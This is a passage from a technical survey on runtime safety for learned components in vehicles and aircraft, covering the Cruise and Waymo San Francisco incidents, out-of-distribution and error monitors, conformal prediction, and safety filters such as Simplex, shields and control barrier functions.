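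Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing a remote operator to drive the car only where a dedicated system could bring it to an acceptable stop without any connection. This removes the need to prove that the connection never fails. It also makes remote driving less useful, because the places where the car most needs help are often those where a reliable automatic stop would be hardest to build. They illustrate the concept with an example but have not tested it on the road.

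Two cases from San Francisco show how these problems arise in service. One involved a car that moved when it should have stayed where it was, and the other involved many cars that waited instead of moving.

### Cruise and the October 2023 collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which could not avoid hitting her. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, held by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles per hour.

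A stationary car in a traffic lane can cause further crashes, so Cruise designed its cars to pull over as a fallback after some kinds of collision and to stay put after others. The choice depended on how the software classified the collision. The engineering firm Exponent later investigated the pedestrian incident for Cruise. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the car detected and tracked the pedestrian correctly before the impact, but pulled over because it then classified the impact as a side collision.

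Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports two further errors that Exponent found. The car had little reason to move because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but it did not recognise that it was in that lane. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras from the impact until the final stop, but the software only briefly detected her legs and neither classified nor tracked her. The sensors were working, but the fallback relied on the same perception software that had just misjudged the situation, so one fault made both the normal driving and the response to the crash fail.

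In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, a car might pull over when it should remain stationary after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise developed an update and, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported, installed it first on its supervised test cars. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* gives Cruise's estimate that without the update a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a company would have to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, so such a fault has to be found by analysis or in staged tests.

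Forbidding a car to move after any collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave cars standing in fast traffic after minor bumps. A better rule is that the car stays put unless it has confirmed that the space beneath and around it is clear. Under this rule, the Cruise car would have stayed put instead of driving when it detected no one there, because a missing detection does not show that the space is clear.

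### Waymo and the December 2025 power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes they first send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that this procedure had worked well in smaller outages.

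The difference this time was the number of cars requesting confirmation at once. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded the usual volume, responses took longer, and some cars waited at intersections for a response.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that the remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits long. At 50, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and the next one has to wait five minutes. The waiting cars slow traffic, which can lead more cars to ask for help.

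Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. Over the eleven hours, it recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the others. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers, so 1,593 is an upper limit on the number caused by dark signals.

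SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked firefighters on their way to a burning building. A third was in the way at the substation, and crews had to move it. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

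Waymo says there were no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. However, firefighters met the car at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., although it may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service was suspended. The suspension did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to leave the area or find somewhere to park. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

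Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. No individual car misread its surroundings as the Cruise car did. A dark traffic light was inside a single car's envelope when a remote worker was available, but the company had no effective limit on how many cars could need a worker at once. The shared pool of workers was a common cause of failure for the whole fleet. A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car separately.

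Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which is in effect an envelope monitor for the fleet. Waymo can also mark a region as having no power, so that cars there cross dark intersections with fewer requests. This reduces the remote workers' load but removes some of their checks, so its safety depends on the cars having been right in nearly all the cases where they used to ask. Waymo reports that its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully, but that is a weaker claim than a measured error rate for unconfirmed crossings.

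Besides software changes, the city wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them, and has asked the state to require both. At a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, Waymo apologised and described better training for its hotline staff, but declined to disclose how many cars each remote worker supports or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. According to a letter from CPUC (2026), the state's regulator of passenger services, Waymo supplied further information in May on keeping riders safe during disruptions, after the regulator's staff asked for it. Without the number of cars per worker, outsiders cannot calculate how large an outage the present arrangement could handle.

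## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

A fault such as the tape on the drone's lens shows up only in the image or in the network's response to it. Engineers monitor both to estimate whether an input is unlike the training data and whether the model is likely to be wrong on it.

Guérin and colleagues point out that the same methods can detect both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. Each method computes a score and rejects the input if the score crosses a threshold. The only difference is whether engineers test how well the score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones or correct outputs from errors.

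### Simple image statistics

The cheapest check compares a few properties of the image with those of the training images.

| Statistic | Calculation | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average of all pixel values | Night, glare |
| Saturation | For each pixel, (largest − smallest) / largest of its red, green and blue values, then the average | Fog, a faulty colour channel |
| Entropy | −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*, where *pₖ* is the share of pixels with grey level *k* | Fog, a covered lens |
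| Edge strength | Average difference between neighbouring pixels | Blur lowers it, noise raises it |

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, simulate haze by mixing every pixel value *x* with a uniform haze colour *C*:

*x*′ = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*

An image that uses all 256 grey levels equally often has an entropy of 8 bits. Haze of strength ε = 0.75 compresses these into 64 levels, which reduces the entropy to 6 bits and the edge strength to a quarter of its original value.

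For each statistic, engineers can reject images below the 1st percentile of the training images or above the 99th. Four such checks together reject at most about 8% of new images of the same kind. The computation takes little more than one pass over the pixels, and the reason for an alarm is easy to understand. However, these statistics barely depend on what the image shows, so a sofa on a motorway leaves all four almost unchanged.

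### Distance from the training data

Each layer of a network converts the image into a list of numbers called activations. Distance scores usually measure how far the activations of the last layer before the output, known as features, are from the features of the training images.

The Mahalanobis distance allows for how widely the features spread and how they vary together. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a common version, which uses the smallest distance to any class:

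*d*(*x*)² = min over classes *c* of (φ(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ_c)

Here φ(*x*) is the list of features, μ_c is its average over the training images of class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix. For a nearest-neighbour score, developers instead store the features of every training image and measure the distance from φ(*x*) to the closest one, or to the *k*-th closest. For either score, they often choose the threshold that accepts 95% of held-out familiar images.

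Suppose a network has two features, and four training images of runways give the values (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 4). Their average is (3, 3), each feature has a variance of 2.5, and the covariance is 2. All four images have a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41. A new image at (4.5, 1.5) has a distance of 3, because high first values come with high second values in the training images. An image at (3, 3) has a distance of 0, even though no training image lies there. The nearest-neighbour score does reflect this gap, since the closest training image is 2.24 away.

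The nearest-neighbour score needs far more memory than the Mahalanobis score. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. With 1,024 features per image, the Mahalanobis score requires storing about 2 million numbers. The nearest-neighbour score requires storing about 1.3 billion, or roughly 5 gigabytes, and searching them for every new image.

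### Boxes around the activations

Box abstraction stores only the smallest and largest value of each activation. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, describe it as a box built from the training images. If neuron *i* ranged from *lᵢ* to *uᵢ* on the training images of a class, the monitor rejects a new image that the network assigns to this class when

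*aᵢ* < *lᵢ* or *aᵢ* > *uᵢ* for at least one neuron *i*

The limits act as the threshold, and engineers can widen them by a margin. For the four runway images, both neurons' values range from 1 to 5. A tighter version groups the images first, then draws one box from 1 to 2 on both axes and another from 4 to 5. The table compares the boxes with the distance scores, which both use a threshold of 2.

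| New image | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.00, accept | 0.71, accept | accept | accept |
| (5.5, 4.5) | 1.67, accept | 0.71, accept | reject | reject |
| (3, 3) | 0.00, accept | 2.24, reject | accept | reject |
| (4.5, 1.5) | 3.00, reject | 2.55, reject | accept | reject |

The single box accepts the odd combination (4.5, 1.5) because it checks each neuron separately. Two boxes reject it, but they also reject (3, 3), which may come from an ordinary runway. Each box needs only two stored numbers and two comparisons per neuron, so even a small onboard computer can run the check.

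Suppose the network also mistook a training image of a motorway for a runway, with activations (9, 1). If engineers include this image, the single box stretches to 9 on the first axis and accepts (5.5, 4.5) along with many stranger images. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend building the boxes only from images the model gets right, so that they describe the model scope instead of the training data. One of their networks got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Across 54 test scenarios, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. The share of rejections that were real errors stayed at about 68%, so roughly a third of the rejected outputs were correct.

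### Confidence, energy and disagreement

A classifier's last layer computes a number *z_c* for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

*p_c* = exp(*z_c*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, and the monitor rejects an output whose confidence is too low. This costs almost nothing because the network computes the probabilities anyway. But they depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of (8, 2, 1) and (3, −3, −4) both give a confidence of 0.997, although the second set is much lower throughout. The energy score keeps the overall level:

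*E*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

The energy is about −8 for the first input and −3 for the second, so a monitor that rejects inputs with energies above −5 would reject the second.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that in careful evaluations, more elaborate scores were rarely better than confidence at finding errors, despite confidence's known weakness. On medical images under changed conditions, no score was consistently best.

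Engineers can choose a threshold by plotting the error rate among accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) calls this plot the risk-coverage curve. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that picks a threshold with a guaranteed limit on this error rate. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 held-out images and the model gets 10 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%. Trying many thresholds on the same images requires a stricter calculation. The limit applies only to images of the same kind as the held-out ones, and *ShiftGuard* warns that uncertainty estimates can degrade sharply when the data change.

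Malicious software changes constantly, which makes it a hard test for confidence scores. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) used different scores to rank each month's samples by how uncertain the classifier was. On one dataset, an analyst who checked the 400 most uncertain samples by hand each month would have found, on average, at most a third of that month's errors, whichever score was used.

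An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. Engineers average their probabilities and split the uncertainty of the average into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

Suppose two networks choose between "runway" and "taxiway". If both give each label a 50% probability, the entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit and their disagreement is 0. If one is certain of "runway" and the other of "taxiway", the average and its entropy are the same, but the disagreement is 1 bit. The entropy of the average is the natural score for likely errors, and disagreement is a common score for unfamiliar inputs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains the underlying distinction between uncertainty about the right model, which better training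 can reduce, and real ambiguity in the labels, which it cannot remove. Five networks need about five times the computation and memory of one, and they can all make the same mistake if they learned from the same flawed data.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs a trained model and a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. For each calibration example, engineers compute the score *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct label. With *n* examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold *q* is the score at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. For a new image, the set contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

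With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th-smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. For an image with probabilities of 0.55 for "runway", 0.40 for "taxiway" and 0.05 for "road", the set is {runway, taxiway}. Engineers can have the system reject any input whose set is empty or contains more than one label. The method adds one comparison per label during operation.

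The guarantee follows from how the new image's score ranks among the calibration scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires no assumption about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a bad model, although its sets will be large. The threshold of the data-derived envelope in autoSAFE is based on the same argument.

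The 90% guarantee is an average over all images. If nine out of ten images are clear and their sets contain the right label 95% of the time, the sets for the hazy images could contain it only 45% of the time and the average would still be 90% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90). The guarantee also doesn't separately limit how often single-label sets are wrong.

The guarantee relies on the calibration images and the new image being exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A changed environment breaks exchangeability. If engineers calibrate in summer and the aircraft then flies in winter fog, the correct label may get a low probability much more often, and the sets may omit it far more than 10% of the time. Recalibrating can restore the guarantee but requires correctly labelled images from the new conditions. Successive video frames also resemble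 each other too closely to count as separate examples.

### Errors that appear over time

Ferreira and colleagues give flickering objects as one sign that a detector may be failing. A real pedestrian cannot disappear for a tenth of a second and return. A monitor can predict where the box around each object should be in the next frame and raise an alarm if the new box overlaps the predicted one by less than, say, half. This requires little computation, but the system has to store several frames. Waiting for three frames before raising the alarm avoids some false alarms, but at ten frames per second it delays the alarm by 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 6 metres.

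This check misses consistent errors. A box that stays around the same taxiway for the whole approach moves as smoothly as a correct one, and a pedestrian whom the detector never finds produces no flickering box. Confidence scores don't reveal the missed pedestrian either, because a missed object may leave no box to score, as *TRIM* (2026) points out. *TRIM* monitors statistics of the internal activations over time in detectors that use laser scans. The scan still contains points from the missed object, so the activations may show traces of it.

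### Forecasting a safety violation

Engineers can also train a monitor to predict failures directly. Vardal and colleagues do this for a road-sign classifier. They add haze and blur of different strengths to ordinary images and measure the classifier's accuracy at each combination. They then train a second network to predict from an image which of three accuracy bands applies. The car drives normally if the predicted accuracy is above 70%, limits its speed if it is between 40% and 70%, and stops or hands over to a person if it is below 40%.

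The monitor needs no correct labels during operation, because it learned how accuracy depends on visible damage to the image. Its output describes the overall conditions rather than whether a particular sign was read correctly, so a classifier in the "normal" band might still misread almost three signs in ten. The monitor was also not trained on problems that nobody simulated, such as a sticker covering part of a sign.

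A wrong output does not always cause harm. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance from it. They forecast the danger to the whole system instead. In one case study, a learned component estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres, so the safety metric is

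*y*(*t*) = |actual distance from the centreline at time *t*| − 5

A violation occurs when *y* is zero or more. The forecaster receives recent values of *y*, the component's recent outputs, and a description of the scenario, such as the sun's angle. It predicts a probability distribution for *y* at each upcoming time step. The monitor uses the dangerous tail of this distribution rather than the average. For example, if the average forecast is −0.8 but there is a 5% chance of a value above 0.2, a monitor that uses the worst 5% raises an alarm.

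Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models in simulations of this aircraft and of a car keeping its lane. The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately, and its speed and use of computing resources were acceptable. The method does not need access to the component's training data or internal activations, which is useful when another company supplied the component. But the forecaster is also a learned component, trained on simulations. It depends on knowing the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline, which Sharifi and colleagues calculate from GPS positions, so an error in that distance corrupts the forecast.

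### Recent results for classifiers

In 2021 Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than random rejection. Newer detectors usually do much better than chance, but their results vary greatly with the unfamiliar images used. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined a strong ImageNet classifier with 21 detectors. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted the unfamiliar images it also accepted. The table shows the best detector for each collection of unfamiliar images.

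| Collection of unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Easiest of 11 older collections (plants) | 1.2% |
| Hardest of the 11 | 48.2% |
| CLEAN-OOD (checked by hand) | 12.2% |
| NINCO (checked by hand) | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD (checked by hand) | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Some of the older figures are too high because those collections contain images of familiar classes, which a detector should accept. But the table is too favourable in another respect, because the best detector differs between collections and an engineer would have to choose one in advance.

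The images in the last collection are hard because they come from ImageNet itself, where the original annotators mislabelled them. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The 65% is therefore a result for very similar classes, not an estimate for ordinary use.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector performs as well as the best one on NINCO. Of 100,000 images, it correctly rejects about 83 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, but it also rejects 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Whether the system can tolerate this loss of availability depends on its fallback.

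Another common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100 and chance gives 50. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that softmax confidence scored 90.7 for a classifier with ten classes of small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 77.8 for one with a hundred classes (CIFAR-100). The original Mahalanobis score was lower, at 89.7 and 69.4 respectively. Newer versions that first scale the feature vectors to the same length were among the best in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests.

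Developers sometimes train a detector on examples of unfamiliar images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested whether this also helps it detect unfamiliar images from a source absent from its training data. They used 11 ImageNet networks and 6 kinds of network for CIFAR-100. The table compares the AUROC of a detector fitted to the networks' features with that of a simple distance score that needs no unfamiliar examples.

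| Familiar data | Fitted, new images from a known source | Fitted, images from a new source | Simple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9 | 91.7 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 74.7 | 80.8 |

Most of the apparent gain disappeared when the unfamiliar images came from a new source, and on CIFAR-100 the fitted detector did worse than the simple score. The detector had largely learned to recognise particular image collections. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not hurt performance in this way. A test for a safety case should hold back whole sources of unfamiliar images, because holding back only individual images hides this problem.

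### Recent results for object detectors

An object detector can mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one or ignore it. The usual measures score only the boxes that the detector draws, so they leave out the objects it ignores. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used benchmark and found that a detector trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images from one unfamiliar collection, so the published scores for that collection described only about 40% of its images. Some of the benchmark's images also contained people and other familiar objects when they were supposed to have none, so the benchmark counted some correct boxes as errors.

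Montoya and colleagues removed these images and added measures of how many unfamiliar objects a detector finds, misses or mislabels. Objects that resemble familiar ones, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs, were easier to locate but more often mistaken for the familiar class. Less similar objects were missed more often. A monitor that scores boxes can help with mislabeled objects but not with missed ones.

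A newer check uses a second model to confirm each box. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) gives the detector's class name to SAM3, a large model that finds objects from a verbal description, and rejects the box if SAM3 does not find such an object there. In the reported tests, it rejected 5.00% of boxes on familiar data. Of these 5 percentage points, 4.73 were boxes with the wrong class or no object, which are successful rejections for safety, and only 0.27 were correct boxes. The benchmark counts all of these rejections as mistakes by the monitor. The method's drawback is that a second large model must run during operation.

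### Objections to unfamiliarity as a warning sign

Guérin and colleagues object that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error. The perfect detector they simulated did even worse on altered or attacked versions of familiar images than on new classes, missing a larger share of the errors and also rejecting many correct outputs. The choice of test also changed which monitor looked best. The box monitor was clearly the most cautious of six when they counted errors caught, but not when they counted unfamiliar images caught. They recommend judging every monitor by the errors it catches, on test sets that include unfamiliar images.

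This is the right standard wherever the correct answers are available. In operation they often are not, and Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that engineers therefore use changes in the data as a substitute for measured accuracy. Before deployment, engineers can count errors only in conditions that someone thought to test. An unfamiliarity score can raise an alarm at the first snowfall, before anyone has labelled a snowy image, and is most useful as a warning that the measured error rate may no longer apply. Both kinds of monitor are therefore useful, and Dario and colleagues combine them on runway images. A later section gives the results.

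Li and colleagues argue that the common scores do not measure unfamiliarity. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7, barely above chance, because its training had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs. Confidence fails for a different reason. A classifier is uncertain about a familiar photograph that shows both a desk and a computer, but it can be confident about an unfamiliar pattern of stripes.

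They also examine the usual remedies:

- Larger models help slowly. On a hard collection, even features from a very large network left an error of over 5% when they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images.
- Training a network to be uncertain on unfamiliar examples improved detection on most collections, but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%.
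- An extra class for "anything else" worked only for objects similar to the examples. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, the network recognised bottles as "anything else" but not hamsters.
- Ensembles and related methods can get worse as familiar data accumulate, because the possible models agree more closely, even on images unlike any of the data.

The objection is weaker against monitors meant to find errors. Uncertainty between "desk" and "computer" is weak evidence about whether an input is familiar, but it is a good reason to distrust the label. Rozumnyi and colleagues also show that large models trained on images and text can contain the missing features. When they gave one such model the correct names of the unfamiliar objects in their collection, it wrongly accepted only 6.0% of the images. With the best list of names generated in advance, it wrongly accepted about 51%. Supplying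 names therefore helps where engineers can list the likely unfamiliar objects, such as animals near an airfield, but helps much less on a road, where the next unfamiliar object may be one that nobody listed.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends work from 2022, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, however much familiar data it receives. Intuitively, the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar inputs, which could be almost anything and could even overlap with the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice.

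Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that learnability depends largely on how learning is defined. The strict definition requires one fixed amount of data to be enough in every case. If the amount may vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper provides algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. This only partly helps engineers, who may be unable to tell when they have enough data without knowing in advance which case they face.

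An attacker can craft inputs that mislead the monitor as well as the model. In their survey of safety monitors, Ferreira and colleagues warn that such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors and call for specific defences. Good results on fog, noise and new classes are therefore not evidence that a monitor protects against an attacker.

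## Overriding unsafe actions: backup controllers and safety filters

Input and output monitors estimate whether a model is right, whereas a safety filter checks the resulting action. The filter leaves the learned component in control as long as the system can still return to a safe state. The component can then make many mistakes without causing an accident, provided the filter has correct information about a few things, such as the distance to the car ahead.

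### A simple controller behind a capable one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a switch between them.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove this for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items. They then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the list is out of order, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting, so the final list is always correct however badly the fast program performs.

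There may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore proposes checking only whether the verified controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the system carries out the command, even if it is a poor one. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while its secondary controller uses the older control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

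Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, give an exact rule for the switch. They call a state recoverable if the backup controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on, without any time limit. The switch checks the system at regular intervals. It leaves the capable controller in charge only if two conditions hold for everything that could happen before the next check:

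- the system cannot enter an unsafe state;
- the system will be in a recoverable state when the next check comes.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, each check guarantees that it will still be in one at the next check, so the backup never takes over too late.

### When a braking car must switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller only brakes, at 6 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. The car covers 7.5 metres before it starts to slow and another 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop. The filter must act before the gap falls to that distance.

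How much earlier the switch has to hand over depends on the time between checks. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the learned controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² in between. By the next check, the car could be 1.5 metres closer and travelling at 15.3 m/s, and it would then need 27.2 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to hand over at a gap of about 28.7 metres.

For one car and one obstacle, simple algebra gives the recoverable states. For systems with many variables, engineers would have to work out every state that the system could reach under the backup controller, indefinitely far into the future, and the cost of this tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Yang and colleagues use a barrier certificate instead. This is a function *B* that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative at the start, and never increases while the backup is in control.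 The system can then never reach an unsafe state. For the car, once the brakes respond, a suitable function is

*B* = *v*²/12 − gap

Full braking reduces *v*²/12 exactly as fast as the gap shrinks, so *B* stays constant. For more complicated systems, optimisation software searches for *B*. It sometimes returns a wrong answer, so Yang and colleagues check the result with a separate logic solver.

### The aviation standard

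The standard ASTM F3269 applies the same pattern to aircraft, where it is called run-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped define its parts, describe them in *ASTM F3269*. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor detects misbehaviour, and a switch then selects one of the recovery functions. All these parts need the level of assurance that regulators would require for the learned component's task, though the learned component itself does not.

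The designer must also show that, at every operating point where the learned component may be in control, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to develop it or forbid operation there, so the choice of backup helps determine the operating envelope. For instance, a drone whose only recovery function is a parachute has no usable recovery function below the height at which the parachute can open.

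The standard's examples use very different backups. In one, a cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot reach a populated area. In another, a machine-learning autopilot is backed up first by a conventional recovery function and then by the pilot.

According to the current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), developers can upgrade the unverified function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. This is useful for learned components, which developers retrain often. But the approval depends on the aircraft behaving as designed, and Yang and colleagues point out that Simplex is not meant to tolerate hardware failures. For example, a backup that relies on full braking is no longer safe if a brake fails.

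### Shields from a written rule

A shield blocks or replaces individual actions, whereas a Simplex switch hands over control completely. Software can generate a shield from a rule, and *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods for doing this. In these methods, engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually or within a certain time. Examples are "two robots should never collide" and "whenever one signal rises, another must rise within five steps". The engineers also supply a model of the environment that lists what can follow each action.

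The software treats safety as a game against the environment. It first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state and allows all others.

For example, a car moves along a row of cells and must never enter the obstacle's cell. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one cell per step, or keep it, and then it moves. With four free cells ahead and a speed of 2, the shield blocks acceleration to 3. That move would leave one free cell, but the car would need three more to stop, two in the next step and one in the step after that. The shield allows the car to stay at a speed of 2, which leaves two free cells when it needs only one to stop.

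Some shields remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and others replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Developers can use either kind during training and operation, although an agent may come to depend on its shield, as a later section explains.

The main obstacle is that the software has to analyse every state the system could reach, and the number of states multiplies with each added variable. Könighofer and colleagues describe a version that analyses only the next few steps while the system runs. It has no guaranteed limit on computing time, so it suits systems that can tolerate delays. When chance makes complete safety impossible, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose probability of staying safe is too low.

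### Control barrier functions

Real cars do not move in cells, and a brake command can take any value in a range. For continuous motion, engineers can use a control barrier function *h*, which is zero or positive in the states they want to allow and negative in all others. The filter permits an action only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where the designer chooses the positive number γ. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the system never leaves the allowed states. If the learned controller requests a forbidden action, the filter usually substitutes the closest permitted one.

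For the braking car, *h* = gap − *v*²/12, which is the barrier certificate with its sign reversed. If *a* is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes

*a* ≤ −6 + 6γ*h*/*v*

The brakes respond half a second late, so the filter must use the gap expected at that later time. At a constant 15 m/s, that gap is 7.5 metres shorter than the current one. The limits below assume this speed and γ = 1 per second.

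| Gap now (m) | Gap when the brakes respond (m) | *h* (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5 | 40 | 21.25 | +2.5 |
| 37.5 | 30 | 11.25 | −1.5 |
| 27.5 | 20 | 1.25 | −5.5 |
| 26.25 | 18.75 | 0 | −6 |

A car at a steady speed has to start slowing at a gap of about 41 metres. With γ = 2 it can wait until about 34 metres, but then it has to brake more sharply.

Finding a good *h* is the hard part. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that uses only affine functions, whose graphs are straight lines or flat planes. These are easy to compute but rule out many safe actions. For speeds up to 30 m/s, the lowest straight line that starts at zero and never underestimates the braking distance *v*²/12 is 2.5*v*. At 15 m/s, that line gives 37.5 metres, twice the actual braking distance.

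| Method | When it lets an action through | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The backup could still recover at the next check | A verified backup, its recoverable states, and limits on what can happen between checks |
| Shield | The environment cannot force a later violation | A temporal-logic rule and a finite model of the environment |
| Control barrier function | *h* falls no faster than γ*h* | The function *h* and the equations of motion |

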